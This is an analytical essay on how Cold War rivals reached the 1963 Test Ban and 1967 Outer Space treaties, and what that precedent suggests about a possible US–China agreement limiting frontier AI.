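# From Sputnik to the Outer Space Treaty: what a Cold War precedent shows about a US–China agreement on AI

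## How the space race led to two treaties, 1957–1967

Between 1957 and 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union competed for the lead in rocketry and spaceflight, but they also signed two arms control treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ("the test ban") bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming any part of space and from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

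People now cite the decade in arguments about competition between the United States and China over frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, compared that competition to the space race and said the stakes were higher. A ZNetwork article used his comparison to make a different point, that President John F. Kennedy kept proposing joint projects to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, while racing him. Most of those proposals failed, as did most of the decade's other attempts at agreement.

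### Sputnik

Many of the failures had to do with verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. American governments usually asked for on-site inspection, which meant sending inspectors into the other party's territory, but Soviet governments usually regarded inspectors as spies. This disagreement predated the first satellite. Early in 1957 the United States proposed international verification of the testing of space objects, and in August a Western plan for partial disarmament included an inspection system for outer space. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a short history printed with the text of the 1967 treaty, the Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and about to launch a satellite, did not accept these proposals.

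The Soviet satellite Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October 1957. It was a harmless metal sphere, small and fitted with a radio transmitter. The rocket that launched it alarmed Americans, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. This alarm is usually called the Sputnik shock.

The United States responded by launching its first satellite, Explorer 1, at the end of January 1958. Later that year Congress created NASA, a civilian space agency, and passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration also pushed ahead with new missiles, including the submarine-launched Polaris and the silo-based Minuteman. Fears of a Soviet lead were greatly exaggerated. In *Multiple Means to an End*, a study of Kennedy's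 decision to go to the Moon, Garber notes that Kennedy built much of his early 1960 campaign on a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist.

Between 1959 and 1962 the Western powers made a series of proposals to keep weapons out of space. In September 1960 Eisenhower asked the UN General Assembly to apply to space the principles of the Antarctic Treaty, in which twelve countries had agreed the year before to keep military activity and new territorial claims out of Antarctica. The Soviet government said it would restrict space to peaceful uses only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept short- and medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union had no such bases near American territory, so long-range rockets mattered more to it. Western governments refused, saying the trade would upset the military balance.

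### The testing moratorium, 1958–1961

Negotiations on nuclear testing got further for a while. Open-air tests spread radioactive fallout far beyond the test sites, and by the late 1950s public protest was growing. The Soviet Union had proposed a ban in May 1955 as part of a plan that also closed all foreign military bases. Eisenhower endorsed a ban in 1957, on the condition that it came with international inspections and an end to producing bomb material. Each package contained something the other government was sure to reject. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* describes the earlier proposals of the decade as mostly propaganda.

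In March 1958 the Soviet government declared that it would stop testing if nobody else tested. That summer Eisenhower convened an international conference of experts, who met for two months and concluded that a network of monitoring stations, backed by inspections where needed, could police a complete ban. He then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October and to negotiate a treaty in the meantime. The Soviet government accepted. For nearly three years the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held no full-scale nuclear test. (France tested its first bomb in February 1960.)

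The test ban talks stalled over inspections. American negotiators wanted the treaty to include inspection arrangements, while Soviet negotiators wanted to agree on the treaty first and verification afterwards. The talks collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Russia in May 1960, and did not resume until the spring of 1961, under Kennedy. They stalled over inspections again, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

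Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, replied that month by offering a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would need no inspections. The Soviet government said it would accept only a comprehensive ban. Under pressure from Congress and the military, Kennedy authorised underground tests the same month and atmospheric tests from April 1962. The four nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, a record.

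### Kennedy's offer to share the Moon

Kennedy had meanwhile been seeking a second agreement, on space exploration. In his inaugural address in January 1961, he invited the Soviet Union to explore space jointly with the United States, and ten days later he named weather satellites, communications satellites and probes to Mars and Venus as possible projects. Khrushchev responded by linking cooperation in space to disarmament.

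The United States then suffered two humiliations in one week. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space, and on 17 April an American-backed invasion of Cuba began at the Bay of Pigs and quickly failed. Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". On 25 May he told Congress that Americans would land on the Moon before the end of the decade.

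Kennedy had not given up on cooperating with the Soviets in space. Four days before that speech, his brother Robert, the attorney general, had told the Soviet intelligence officer Georgi Bolshakov that the president wanted an agreement on space at the coming summit in Vienna. At the summit in early June, Kennedy proposed to Khrushchev that the two countries go to the Moon together. According to Garber, Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first. The offer became public only in September 1963, more than two years later, according to The Space Review.

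Both leaders had reasons beyond the ones they gave. Kennedy stood to gain prestige from cooperation as well as from competition. American Spacecraft's *The Kennedy Perspective on Space* points out that Soviet agreement would have amounted to recognising the United States as an equal in space when it was behind. The Soviet Union looked ahead in 1961 but had more to hide. Khrushchev's generals, who ran the space effort, opposed joint work because they feared it would expose how weak their intercontinental missile force was.

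Relations over space improved a little in the following months. As Ezell and Ezell (1978) recount in *The Partnership*, a NASA history, the Soviet delegation ended its boycott of the UN's outer space committee in December 1961. After John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth, on 20 February 1962, Khrushchev sent congratulations and called for closer cooperation. Kennedy replied on 7 March, proposing a joint weather satellite system, shared tracking services, a survey of the Earth's magnetic field, communications experiments and exchanges on space medicine. He also raised unmanned exploration of the Moon's surface.

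The two governments assigned the talks to Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Before the main round, Dryden asked the State Department whether the president wanted real cooperation or propaganda, and learned that he wanted to cooperate as far as the Soviets would. Dryden and Blagonravov met in Geneva at the end of May 1962 and in twelve days agreed on three projects: sharing data from weather satellites, mapping the Earth's magnetic field with coordinated satellites, and a radio experiment with Echo II, an American balloon satellite.

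None of this came close to a joint flight. Blagonravov had said that current programmes were too far along to coordinate, and the first tangible result, the launch of Echo II, came only in January 1964. Cross (2022) concedes in *International Cooperation during the Space Race* that the effort to cooperate was often stronger than the cooperation that resulted.

### Cuba and the test ban

In October 1962 American officials discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of much of the United States. Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October, imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. For several days the two countries were close to nuclear war. By early November the Soviet Union was dismantling the bases.

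Kennedy halted all further action on the space agreement until the crisis was over, and the public announcement slipped to December. But within weeks people on both sides were talking about much larger agreements. The National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space* (2021) summarises a Soviet telegram from November about a conversation in which Kennedy's adviser John McCloy suggested a test ban, a ban on the military use of space and even a joint mission to Venus.

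On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections under a test ban and allow two or three at most. The Americans wanted more, and the two sides haggled into the spring. In April 1963 the American and British governments proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev agreed.

Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on 10 June 1963 in a speech at American University in Washington. He pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev replied on 2 July. He withdrew his offer of inspections, but he also dropped his demand for a comprehensive ban and said that a treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and the seas was feasible because it would avoid the inspection question.

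This was close to what Kennedy and Macmillan had offered 22 months earlier, in September 1961, but this time the Soviet reply was different. How much of that change was due to the Cuban missile crisis is a matter of judgement. DPLA's *The Beginnings of Cooperation* calls the crisis the catalyst for possible cooperation in space, which is hard to reconcile with the dates, since Dryden and Blagonravov had settled their three projects four months before it. The crisis is a more plausible cause of the test ban. Kimball and Boese attribute both governments' eagerness to ease tensions to the crisis and the public outcry over fallout.

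Averell Harriman, who led the American and British delegation, met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July. Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection. He said American assurances that inspectors would not spy were like a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The negotiators turned to the limited ban and finished it on 25 July. The three governments signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

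Kennedy told Americans that the treaty would ease tensions, end the fallout from atmospheric tests, help slow the spread of nuclear weapons and strengthen the country's security. He doubted that the Senate would approve it without strong public support. He won the reluctant endorsement of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising vigorous underground testing. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October 1963.

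### Space at the United Nations, 1963

After signing the test ban, the Soviet government stopped demanding the removal of American bases as a condition for an agreement on space. On 19 September Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the General Assembly that his country wanted to ban nuclear weapons in orbit. Kennedy spoke there the next day, agreed to negotiate such a ban, and publicly repeated the suggestion he had made privately in Vienna that the two countries go to the Moon together.

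Soviet diplomats at the UN seemed delighted. Gromyko called the speech "very good", Smith (1963) reported that day in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*. But Aviation Week's *The U.S.-Russian Moon Landing That Never Happened (1963)* describes a "firestorm" in the United States, with critics charging that the offer could sink the Apollo programme.

The Moon offer failed, though it may have come close to succeeding. *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* (Sietzen, 1997) reports that Khrushchev's son Sergei said, more than thirty years later, that his father had decided in early November 1963 to accept it. By then, according to Garber, Khrushchev had less to hide about his missiles, trusted Kennedy more and wanted to save money. The story relies heavily on one man's memory of private conversations, and the Soviets never publicly accepted the offer. Kennedy was assassinated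 on 22 November, and Khrushchev fell from power the next year.

The proposal on weapons was more successful. On 17 October 1963 the General Assembly unanimously called on all states to keep nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and off celestial bodies. The resolution had no provision for verification, but the United States supported it because officials judged that American tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. A second unanimous resolution, on 13 December, set out general principles, including that states are responsible for damage their spacecraft cause and that any country should help astronauts in distress.

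### The rival drafts of 1966

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, and by 1966 a treaty was becoming urgent. In early February the Soviet Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon; the American Surveyor 1 followed a few months later. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, describes State Department lawyers worrying that astronauts might reach the Moon before any agreement against territorial claims was in place. Secretary of State Dean Rusk also wanted a quick treaty, partly to show that the superpowers could still cooperate despite the Vietnam War.

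Johnson, now president, proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966. His UN ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, called on the Soviet mission four days later, as he recalled in the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 June 1966 from the Permanent Representative* (1966). On 16 June each government submitted its own draft. Goldberg later estimated that the two sides agreed on 80 per cent of the substance when talks opened in Geneva on 12 July, since both had borrowed heavily, sometimes word for word, from the earlier UN resolutions and the Antarctic Treaty. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the Americans quickly accepted the much wider scope of the Soviet draft, which covered all of outer space.

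Two disputes were still open when the Geneva session ended on 4 August, one over the right to visit another country's installations on the Moon and the other over ground stations for tracking satellites. The Soviet delegation wanted any country that hosted a station for one party to offer the same to every party; Gromyko feared that America's allies would otherwise shut Soviet engineers out. The Americans said that each country should decide whom to admit. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, all of which had tracking agreements with the United States, objected to the Soviet clause. Rusk warned Gromyko on 22 September that if the clause stayed, the two superpowers might be the only signatories.

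American officials suspected a deliberate stall, but the Soviet negotiators soon came to see their position as untenable. They also disliked that equal access would give the United States a legal basis for tracking stations on Soviet soil. They gave up the equal-access clause, and in return visits to Moon bases would take place "on a basis of reciprocity" and with advance notice.

Johnson announced agreement on 8 December, and the General Assembly endorsed the text without dissent on 19 December. Representatives signed the Outer Space Treaty in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967. Senators asked sceptical questions at hearings that spring, then approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0 on 25 April. It entered into force on 10 October. Apollo 11 landed the first people on the Moon on 20 July 1969, two and a half years after the signing.

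## What the treaties limited, and why both sides could sign

The race to the Moon and the nuclear arms race both continued after the Outer Space Treaty, so "reached agreement" can mean quite different things when said of the superpowers in these years. Rivals can agree to end their rivalry. They can keep competing within limits that require each to give up something it does or would like to do. They can also rule out moves that neither much wants to make, and so give up little.

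The test ban limited the US–Soviet rivalry more than the Outer Space Treaty did, but neither ended it. Both governments had been exploding bombs in the open air by the dozen, and the test ban prohibited this, although it let them continue testing underground. The Outer Space Treaty mostly prohibited things that neither government wanted to do, as critics complained at the time.

### The terms of the test ban

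Article I of the test ban prohibits weapons tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in space or under water, including explosions for peaceful purposes. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* quotes acting secretary of state George Ball's explanation to Kennedy that, without additional controls, it would be hard to tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. The treaty allows underground explosions as long as they spread no radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that sets them off.

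The treaty has no expiry date, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each kept a veto over amendments. In 1991, when other countries secured a conference on extending the ban to underground tests, the United States made clear it would block the change. The preamble still commits the parties to seek an end to "all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time". The three countries did not agree to a complete ban in 1963 because they could not agree on inspections.

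### Three inspections or seven

In October 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eisenhower that other countries would record any nuclear explosion, so a promise not to test would enforce itself. Eisenhower disagreed, saying that only the largest tests were certain to be noticed in a country as large as the Soviet Union. In 1958 experts in Geneva proposed a monitoring network of 170 to 180 posts on land and ten on ships. Even with that network, inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some tremors.

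A ban on underground tests was hard to verify because a buried bomb shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismologists could not always tell the two apart. Data from American underground tests then showed that the methods recommended in Geneva worked less well than the experts had believed, especially for tremors below 4.75 on the Richter scale. A country could also cheat by exploding a bomb in a large cavity to muffle it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that this method was real, but that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a complete ban could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

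By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept and, as Daley points out, neither was derived from seismic measurements. The Soviet government also had to weigh how much spying it would tolerate. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, who could serve on the teams and which tremors would justify a visit, so settling on five inspections would have left those questions open.

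Leaving out underground tests removed the problem of verification. A bomb that explodes in the open air releases radioactive debris into the wind, and other countries can collect it without entering the testing country's territory. Both governments agreed that their existing equipment could detect tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the seas. By the time the Moscow talks began, the Soviet side does not seem to have expected a wider ban. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, told Kimball and Boese that the Americans telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, the experts on underground tests, and that nobody answered.

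### Testing after 1963

The superpowers did not stop testing after 1963. Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2016*, gives yearly counts for every country that has tested, which add up as follows for the two superpowers:

| | Above ground or under water, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Above ground or under water, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
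| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |

(The American figures include the two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945.)

Testing moved underground, and on average it did not slow down. The United States averaged about 18 explosions a year through 1963 and about 24 a year from 1964 until its last test in 1992. The Soviet Union's average rose from about 15 a year to about 18 over the same two periods, though its testing ended in 1990. The first years of each programme and the moratorium of 1958–1961 lower the earlier averages, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the treaty. Neither country returned to the pace of 1962, when the United States set off 96 explosions and the Soviet Union 79.

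The ban probably restricted the Soviet Union more at first. The Soviets had carried out only two underground tests by the end of 1963, compared with 132 by the United States, so they gave up the only kind of testing in which they had much experience. They held nine tests in 1964 and 14 in 1965. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the ban could increase American nuclear superiority because the United States was better at testing underground.

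The treaty did more to reduce fallout. Neither superpower has tested above ground since, although France and China, which never signed, together carried out 69 more above-ground tests, the last in 1980. Kimball and Boese think this success also reduced public pressure for a complete ban, because the most visible part of the arms race was gone. Governments did not finish negotiating such a ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

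### The terms of the Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty covers much more than weapons. Article I makes space, the Moon and the planets free for all countries to explore and use. Article II prohibits any country from claiming them by declaring sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or in any other way, so planting a flag on the Moon gains a country no territory. Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies and other private bodies do in space, and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities.

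The arms control is in Article IV, which bars the parties from stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. The rules are stricter for the Moon and other celestial bodies, which the parties may use only for peaceful purposes. They may not build military bases, test weapons of any kind or hold military manoeuvres there.

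Orbit, which both militaries were already using, therefore falls under the looser rule. Governments may send a nuclear missile through space to a target, since it only passes through. They may also put conventional weapons and military satellites in orbit, including satellites that spy or help aim weapons. India's delegation called the omission of conventional weapons "disastrous" during the negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* mentions analysts who think the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes could amount to a ban on all weapons in space. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article IV, which applies the phrase "exclusively for peaceful purposes" to the Moon but not to orbit.

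Article XII lets each party visit the others' stations and vehicles, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, where nobody had built a base when the treaty was signed. It gives no right to look inside a satellite, so the treaty provides no inspections to check compliance with its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

Senators noticed this in 1967. *The Province of All Mankind* recounts that Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance conceded that the Soviet Union could put a small number of nuclear weapons into orbit without the United States knowing, but said that so few would not be a significant threat. Four years earlier, American officials had refused to accept this kind of uncertainty about underground tests.

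### The Soviet orbital bombardment system

Two days before its ambassador signed the treaty, the Soviet Union tested a weapon that pushed the limits of Article IV. The test, on 25 January 1967, was the first fully successful one of a fractional orbital bombardment system, a heavy missile designed to put a nuclear warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed an orbit. Such a missile could fly over Antarctica and reach the United States from the south, while the American early warning radars in Alaska and Greenland faced north.

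McNamara told the public about the system that November. He argued that it did not violate the treaty because the weapon never completed an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department thought it a clear violation, but the National Security Council staff preferred to treat it as a kind of long-range missile. Spurgeon Keeny, a member of that staff, warned that vague accusations would make the United States appear to be using the treaty for tactical advantage.

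McNamara's argument is not very convincing, since Article IV sets no minimum number of orbits. The better defence is that the missiles the Soviet Union tested carried no nuclear warheads. The article prohibits placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but not developing a rocket that could put them there. Using the missiles in an attack might have broken the treaty, but by then the two countries would have been in a nuclear war.

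The Soviet Union stopped testing its orbital bombardment system in 1971. A 1991 Russian military report suggested that the tests ended because the United States had no effective missile defence to get around, and did not attribute their end to the treaty. McNamara had called orbital bombardment less accurate and less destructive than ordinary missiles, so the Soviet Union may have given up little.

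### Why both governments agreed

Fallout gave both governments a reason to stop testing in the open air. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini atoll in the Pacific exploded with the force of about 15 million tonnes of TNT, nearly double what its designers expected. The fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and to people on a nearby atoll. Radioactive rain from a Soviet test also fell on Japan. Fear of fallout helps explain why the treaty allows underground explosions only if their radioactive debris stays within the testing country's territory.

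Nuclear tests in space damaged things that both countries valued. In July 1962 the United States exploded a bomb, in a test called Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The electromagnetic pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, and the radiation left in orbit disabled several satellites. Seven weeks later the American and British governments proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Their offer of September 1961 had covered only the atmosphere. Starfish Prime may have prompted the wider proposal, but negotiators had been studying high-altitude tests before it, and the Soviet government rejected this proposal as it had the earlier one.

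Reconnaissance satellites gave both governments another reason to keep space open and free of nuclear explosions. By 1962 both were photographing each other's territory from orbit, and a treaty that demilitarised space completely would have ended this. Senators asked in 1967 whether the treaty would prevent observation from space, and officials said it would not. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the United States to need more reconnaissance satellites to check that the Soviet Union was complying. The treaty suited reconnaissance, but there is less evidence that protecting it was a main reason for signing.

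The low military value of bombs in orbit probably mattered more. American officials had concluded over the previous decade that such bombs would cost more and work less well than missiles launched from the ground or submarines. Each government could renounce them without weakening its forces, and had little to fear if the other cheated on a small scale.

Both treaties also relied on each side checking compliance from outside the other's territory, though it is hard to judge how much this mattered. In July 1963 the negotiators agreed to ban every kind of test except underground ones, the only kind that couldn't be verified without inspectors. This suggests that verification shaped the outcome, but underground tests were also the ones the American military most wanted to keep, so the negotiators may have failed to agree on a complete ban partly because it meant giving up too much. Harriman's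 instructions were to negotiate the most comprehensive treaty possible, which suggests that the inspection dispute was more than a pretext.

Being able to verify a ban from outside was not enough to secure one. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests about as well in September 1961, when the Soviet government refused a ban on them, as in July 1963, when it accepted one. Cameron argues that the difference was political. Both superpowers worried that West Germany might one day build nuclear weapons and try to overturn the division of Europe, and Dean Rusk thought the Soviet Union might regard a West German bomb as a reason for war. After his failure in Cuba, Khrushchev decided that confrontation had run its course. The test ban offered him another way to contain West Germany, because a country that signed it would find it much harder to develop a bomb.

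West Germany also had to find the bargain acceptable. The United States promised to keep a large force there, and McNamara privately assured Chancellor Konrad Adenauer that the West should go on expanding its military power under the treaty. Both superpowers also worried about other countries acquiring nuclear weapons. McNamara thought that as many as seven more might do so in the near term, including China, India and Israel. China never signed the treaty and tested its first bomb in October 1964. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, still thinks the test ban slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

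Cameron's explanation fits the test ban better than the Outer Space Treaty, since no ally was about to put bombs in orbit. The superpowers gave up little of value in the later treaty, which seems enough to explain most of their agreement.

### Did the Outer Space Treaty restrain anyone?

Scholars disagree about whether the 1967 treaty made any difference. Walter McDougall called it "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. The political scientist Everett Dolman sees it as a slick manoeuvre that bought the United States time and checked Soviet expansion. But Hal Brands considers it part of the Johnson administration's successful effort against the arms race, and thinks it helped create the atmosphere for larger agreements on nuclear weapons.

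Stephen Buono's *The Province of All Mankind* takes a position between these. Buono accepts that the treaty did little to slow the development of conventional space weapons, but points out that the US Air Force had serious ambitions for fighting in space. He speculates that without agreed rules, governments might have felt compelled to pursue such ambitions. Wheeler made a similar point in 1967, when he told senators that world opinion would put some pressure on a state thinking of breaking the treaty.

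The dispute over whether the treaty changed anything is about what governments would have done without it, which nobody can test. The sceptics have the stronger case on nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither superpower had much reason to want. Their case is weaker on territorial claims, because State Department lawyers took the possibility of claims on the Moon seriously enough to want a treaty before astronauts got there. No country has claimed any part of the Moon since.

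### The treaties' later record

Both treaties have outlasted the Soviet Union, but governments have added little to them. Koplow (2021) recounts in *Apes on a Treadmill in Space* that three widely accepted space treaties followed within a decade of the Outer Space Treaty, but that governments have concluded no major one since 1979. American and Soviet negotiators held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s without a lasting result. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, which broke an informal moratorium on such tests but did not violate Article IV.

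A breach of Article IV became a more serious possibility in 2024, when American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. That April, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the treaty, and China abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). Even if the accusation is true, developing the weapon on the ground does not violate the treaty, though putting it into orbit would.

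On 14 September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it has weapons in space. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, said the country had "on-orbit space control weapons" able to defend American forces, but did not say what they were. In *US has on-orbit space control weapons*, Secure World Foundation considers jammers or similar devices most likely, partly because US policy is to avoid attacks that create debris. O’Meara (2026) reports in *The U.S. Has Weapons in Space. Now What?* that experts also lean towards jammers but cannot rule out weapons that physically destroy satellites. China responded by warning against an arms race in space, and Russia said that space should be free of all weapons.

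Placing these in orbit does not breach Article IV unless they are weapons of mass destruction, which nobody has suggested. Using them could still be illegal, because Article III applies international law to space, including the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force.

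## The argument that AI rivals can also agree

Verity Harding has argued since 2020 that the Outer Space Treaty gives reason to hope for international agreement on AI. She was Google DeepMind's first global head of policy and now directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge. When she began writing about the treaty, many people in AI doubted that countries could agree even on general principles. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) answered that governments had signed the treaty at a time "at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world".

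She saw four resemblances between AI and early spaceflight. In both cases, the advance could be enormous, nobody knew when or how it would come, a lot could go wrong, and the great powers were on bad terms. She added that the lessons of the past could not be applied directly to the present.

Harding's 2024 book *AI Needs You* discusses the space race alongside the histories of IVF and the internet. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, she wrote of the space race that even under the threat of nuclear war, "compromise and cooperation were still possible". According to a review in the Morning Star, she argues that if governments could agree to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit at the height of the Cold War, they can also ban lethal autonomous weapons, or "killer robots".

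### Why space and not the bomb

Verity Harding thinks the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb is wrong and that repeating it does harm. A government that believes it is in an arms race will refuse to slow down or to help anyone else, and its rivals will react in the same way. In the BCG Henderson Institute podcast *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she says the danger is that people are "making it true by using the analogy".

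In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology published in June 2026, Harding, Turobov and colleagues criticize the arms race idea on several grounds. The historian Lawrence Freedman, for example, describes how domestic pressure can lock states into races as much as real geopolitical need can, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of the essays, also titled *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI. In an essay described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she recommends the space race as the better model because diplomacy turned it into a rivalry with rules.

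The space race is hard to separate from nuclear weapons, though. The rockets were also missiles, and the firmest clause of the Outer Space Treaty is about nuclear weapons. Harding also relies on that treaty even though it required less of its signatories than the test ban did. The test ban stopped something both superpowers had done dozens of times, so it is better evidence that rivals will accept real limits, but it is an awkward example for someone who rejects the bomb as a model. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of her book and two others, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) suggests that the limits on weapons of mass destruction would have been a better precedent for her to use, since those weapons have mostly stayed unused and in state hands.

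The 1960s also offer some evidence against her view of language. Kennedy campaigned on a missile gap and asked for a space programme "in which we could win", but he still signed the test ban. Talk of a race did not prevent agreement, though it may have made it harder. Many Americans were furious when he proposed a joint Moon mission with the Soviet Union.

### Kennedy's offers and a draft treaty

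The ZNetwork article that reversed David Sacks's comparison proposes less than Harding does, only "some basic rules of the road". It argues that China is now making offers of cooperation, as Kennedy did, and the United States is receiving them. In July 2025 Trump launched an AI Action Plan, promising to win the race. Three days later the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed an organisation to promote global cooperation on AI, and in September he presented a further plan at the United Nations.

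However, offers are weak evidence that a country is willing to agree. Both superpowers spent much of the 1950s proposing things they expected the other to refuse, and Khrushchev turned down Kennedy's largest proposal. Li's plans are about sharing technology and setting common standards. As ZNetwork describes them, they would not stop either country from building anything. ZNetwork itself calls part of the UN plan messaging for an American audience. By contrast, Khrushchev gave something up when he agreed to the test ban, since his scientists had barely tested underground.

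People who want to stop superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) use the precedent differently. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book arguing that such AI would lead to human extinction, has a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute. The draft's notes on earlier treaties mention the 1963 test ban as a limit the superpowers "had already agreed" on other kinds of nuclear tests. They also cite a naval treaty that listed by name the ships to be scrapped, and a 1991 treaty that limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads. These treaties are useful mainly as models for writing exact limits.

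Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the same cap, with the United States and China leading a coalition to enforce it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. They say the political will for an agreement does not yet exist, and they make verification central because they expect little trust between the parties. Companies have already trained models with more compute than the cap would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the limit. Both countries would have to give up something they are doing now, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the test ban. They would also have to admit inspectors, which Khrushchev refused.

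### The argument in steps

Harding does not set out her reasoning formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile to each other as the United States and China are now.
2. They still agreed to limit what they did with technologies they were competing over.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made agreement possible.
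4. So the United States and China can agree to limit what they do with AI.

The claim about hostility is plausible, since nothing between Washington and Beijing has matched October 1962. But Harding places the Outer Space Treaty at a time "with superpowers seemingly on the edge of nuclear war", which does not fit the dates. Kennedy suspended work on space cooperation during the Cuban missile crisis, and the superpowers signed their treaties after the crisis had passed. They signed the Outer Space Treaty more than four years later.

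The United States and the Soviet Union did agree to limits, though the Outer Space Treaty mostly restricted things neither side wanted to do. Harding's four resemblances do not establish that AI is similar in the ways that matter. People have good reason to want a treaty when a technology is powerful, unpredictable and dangerous and the countries developing it distrust each other, but those conditions do not give the governments a reason to sign one. The governments of the 1960s had more particular reasons: fallout frightened their own citizens, bombs in orbit were poor weapons, and each side could check on the other from outside its territory. Whether Washington and Beijing have similar reasons to limit AI depends on facts about AI itself.

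### Possible, likely, helped by rivalry

People can draw several conclusions from the decade, which need different kinds of evidence. The most modest is that intense rivals can agree. One clear case refutes the claim that rivals never agree, and the decade has two. This is a fair answer to the sceptics Harding addressed in 2020, but it gives a government that does not want a treaty no reason to sign one.

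To show that agreement is likely, someone would have to count the rivalries over new technologies, including those that produced no agreement. Harding's cases cannot supply that count, because she chose them for their encouraging lessons. Chesterman's review also covers Waqar Zaidi's history of two failed campaigns between 1920 and 1950 to put aviation and atomic energy under international control.

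The decade produced far more failed proposals than treaties. Their ratio is not a reliable estimate of the probability of agreement, because governments made some proposals for show and repeated others several times, but it gives no support to the idea that rivals usually agree. Harding does not claim that they do. When Khalili (2026), in *Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, asked her whether the world could have both fierce competition and safe AI, she said it was possible. When he asked whether it was likely, she replied only that talk of a race does not help anyone plan calmly.

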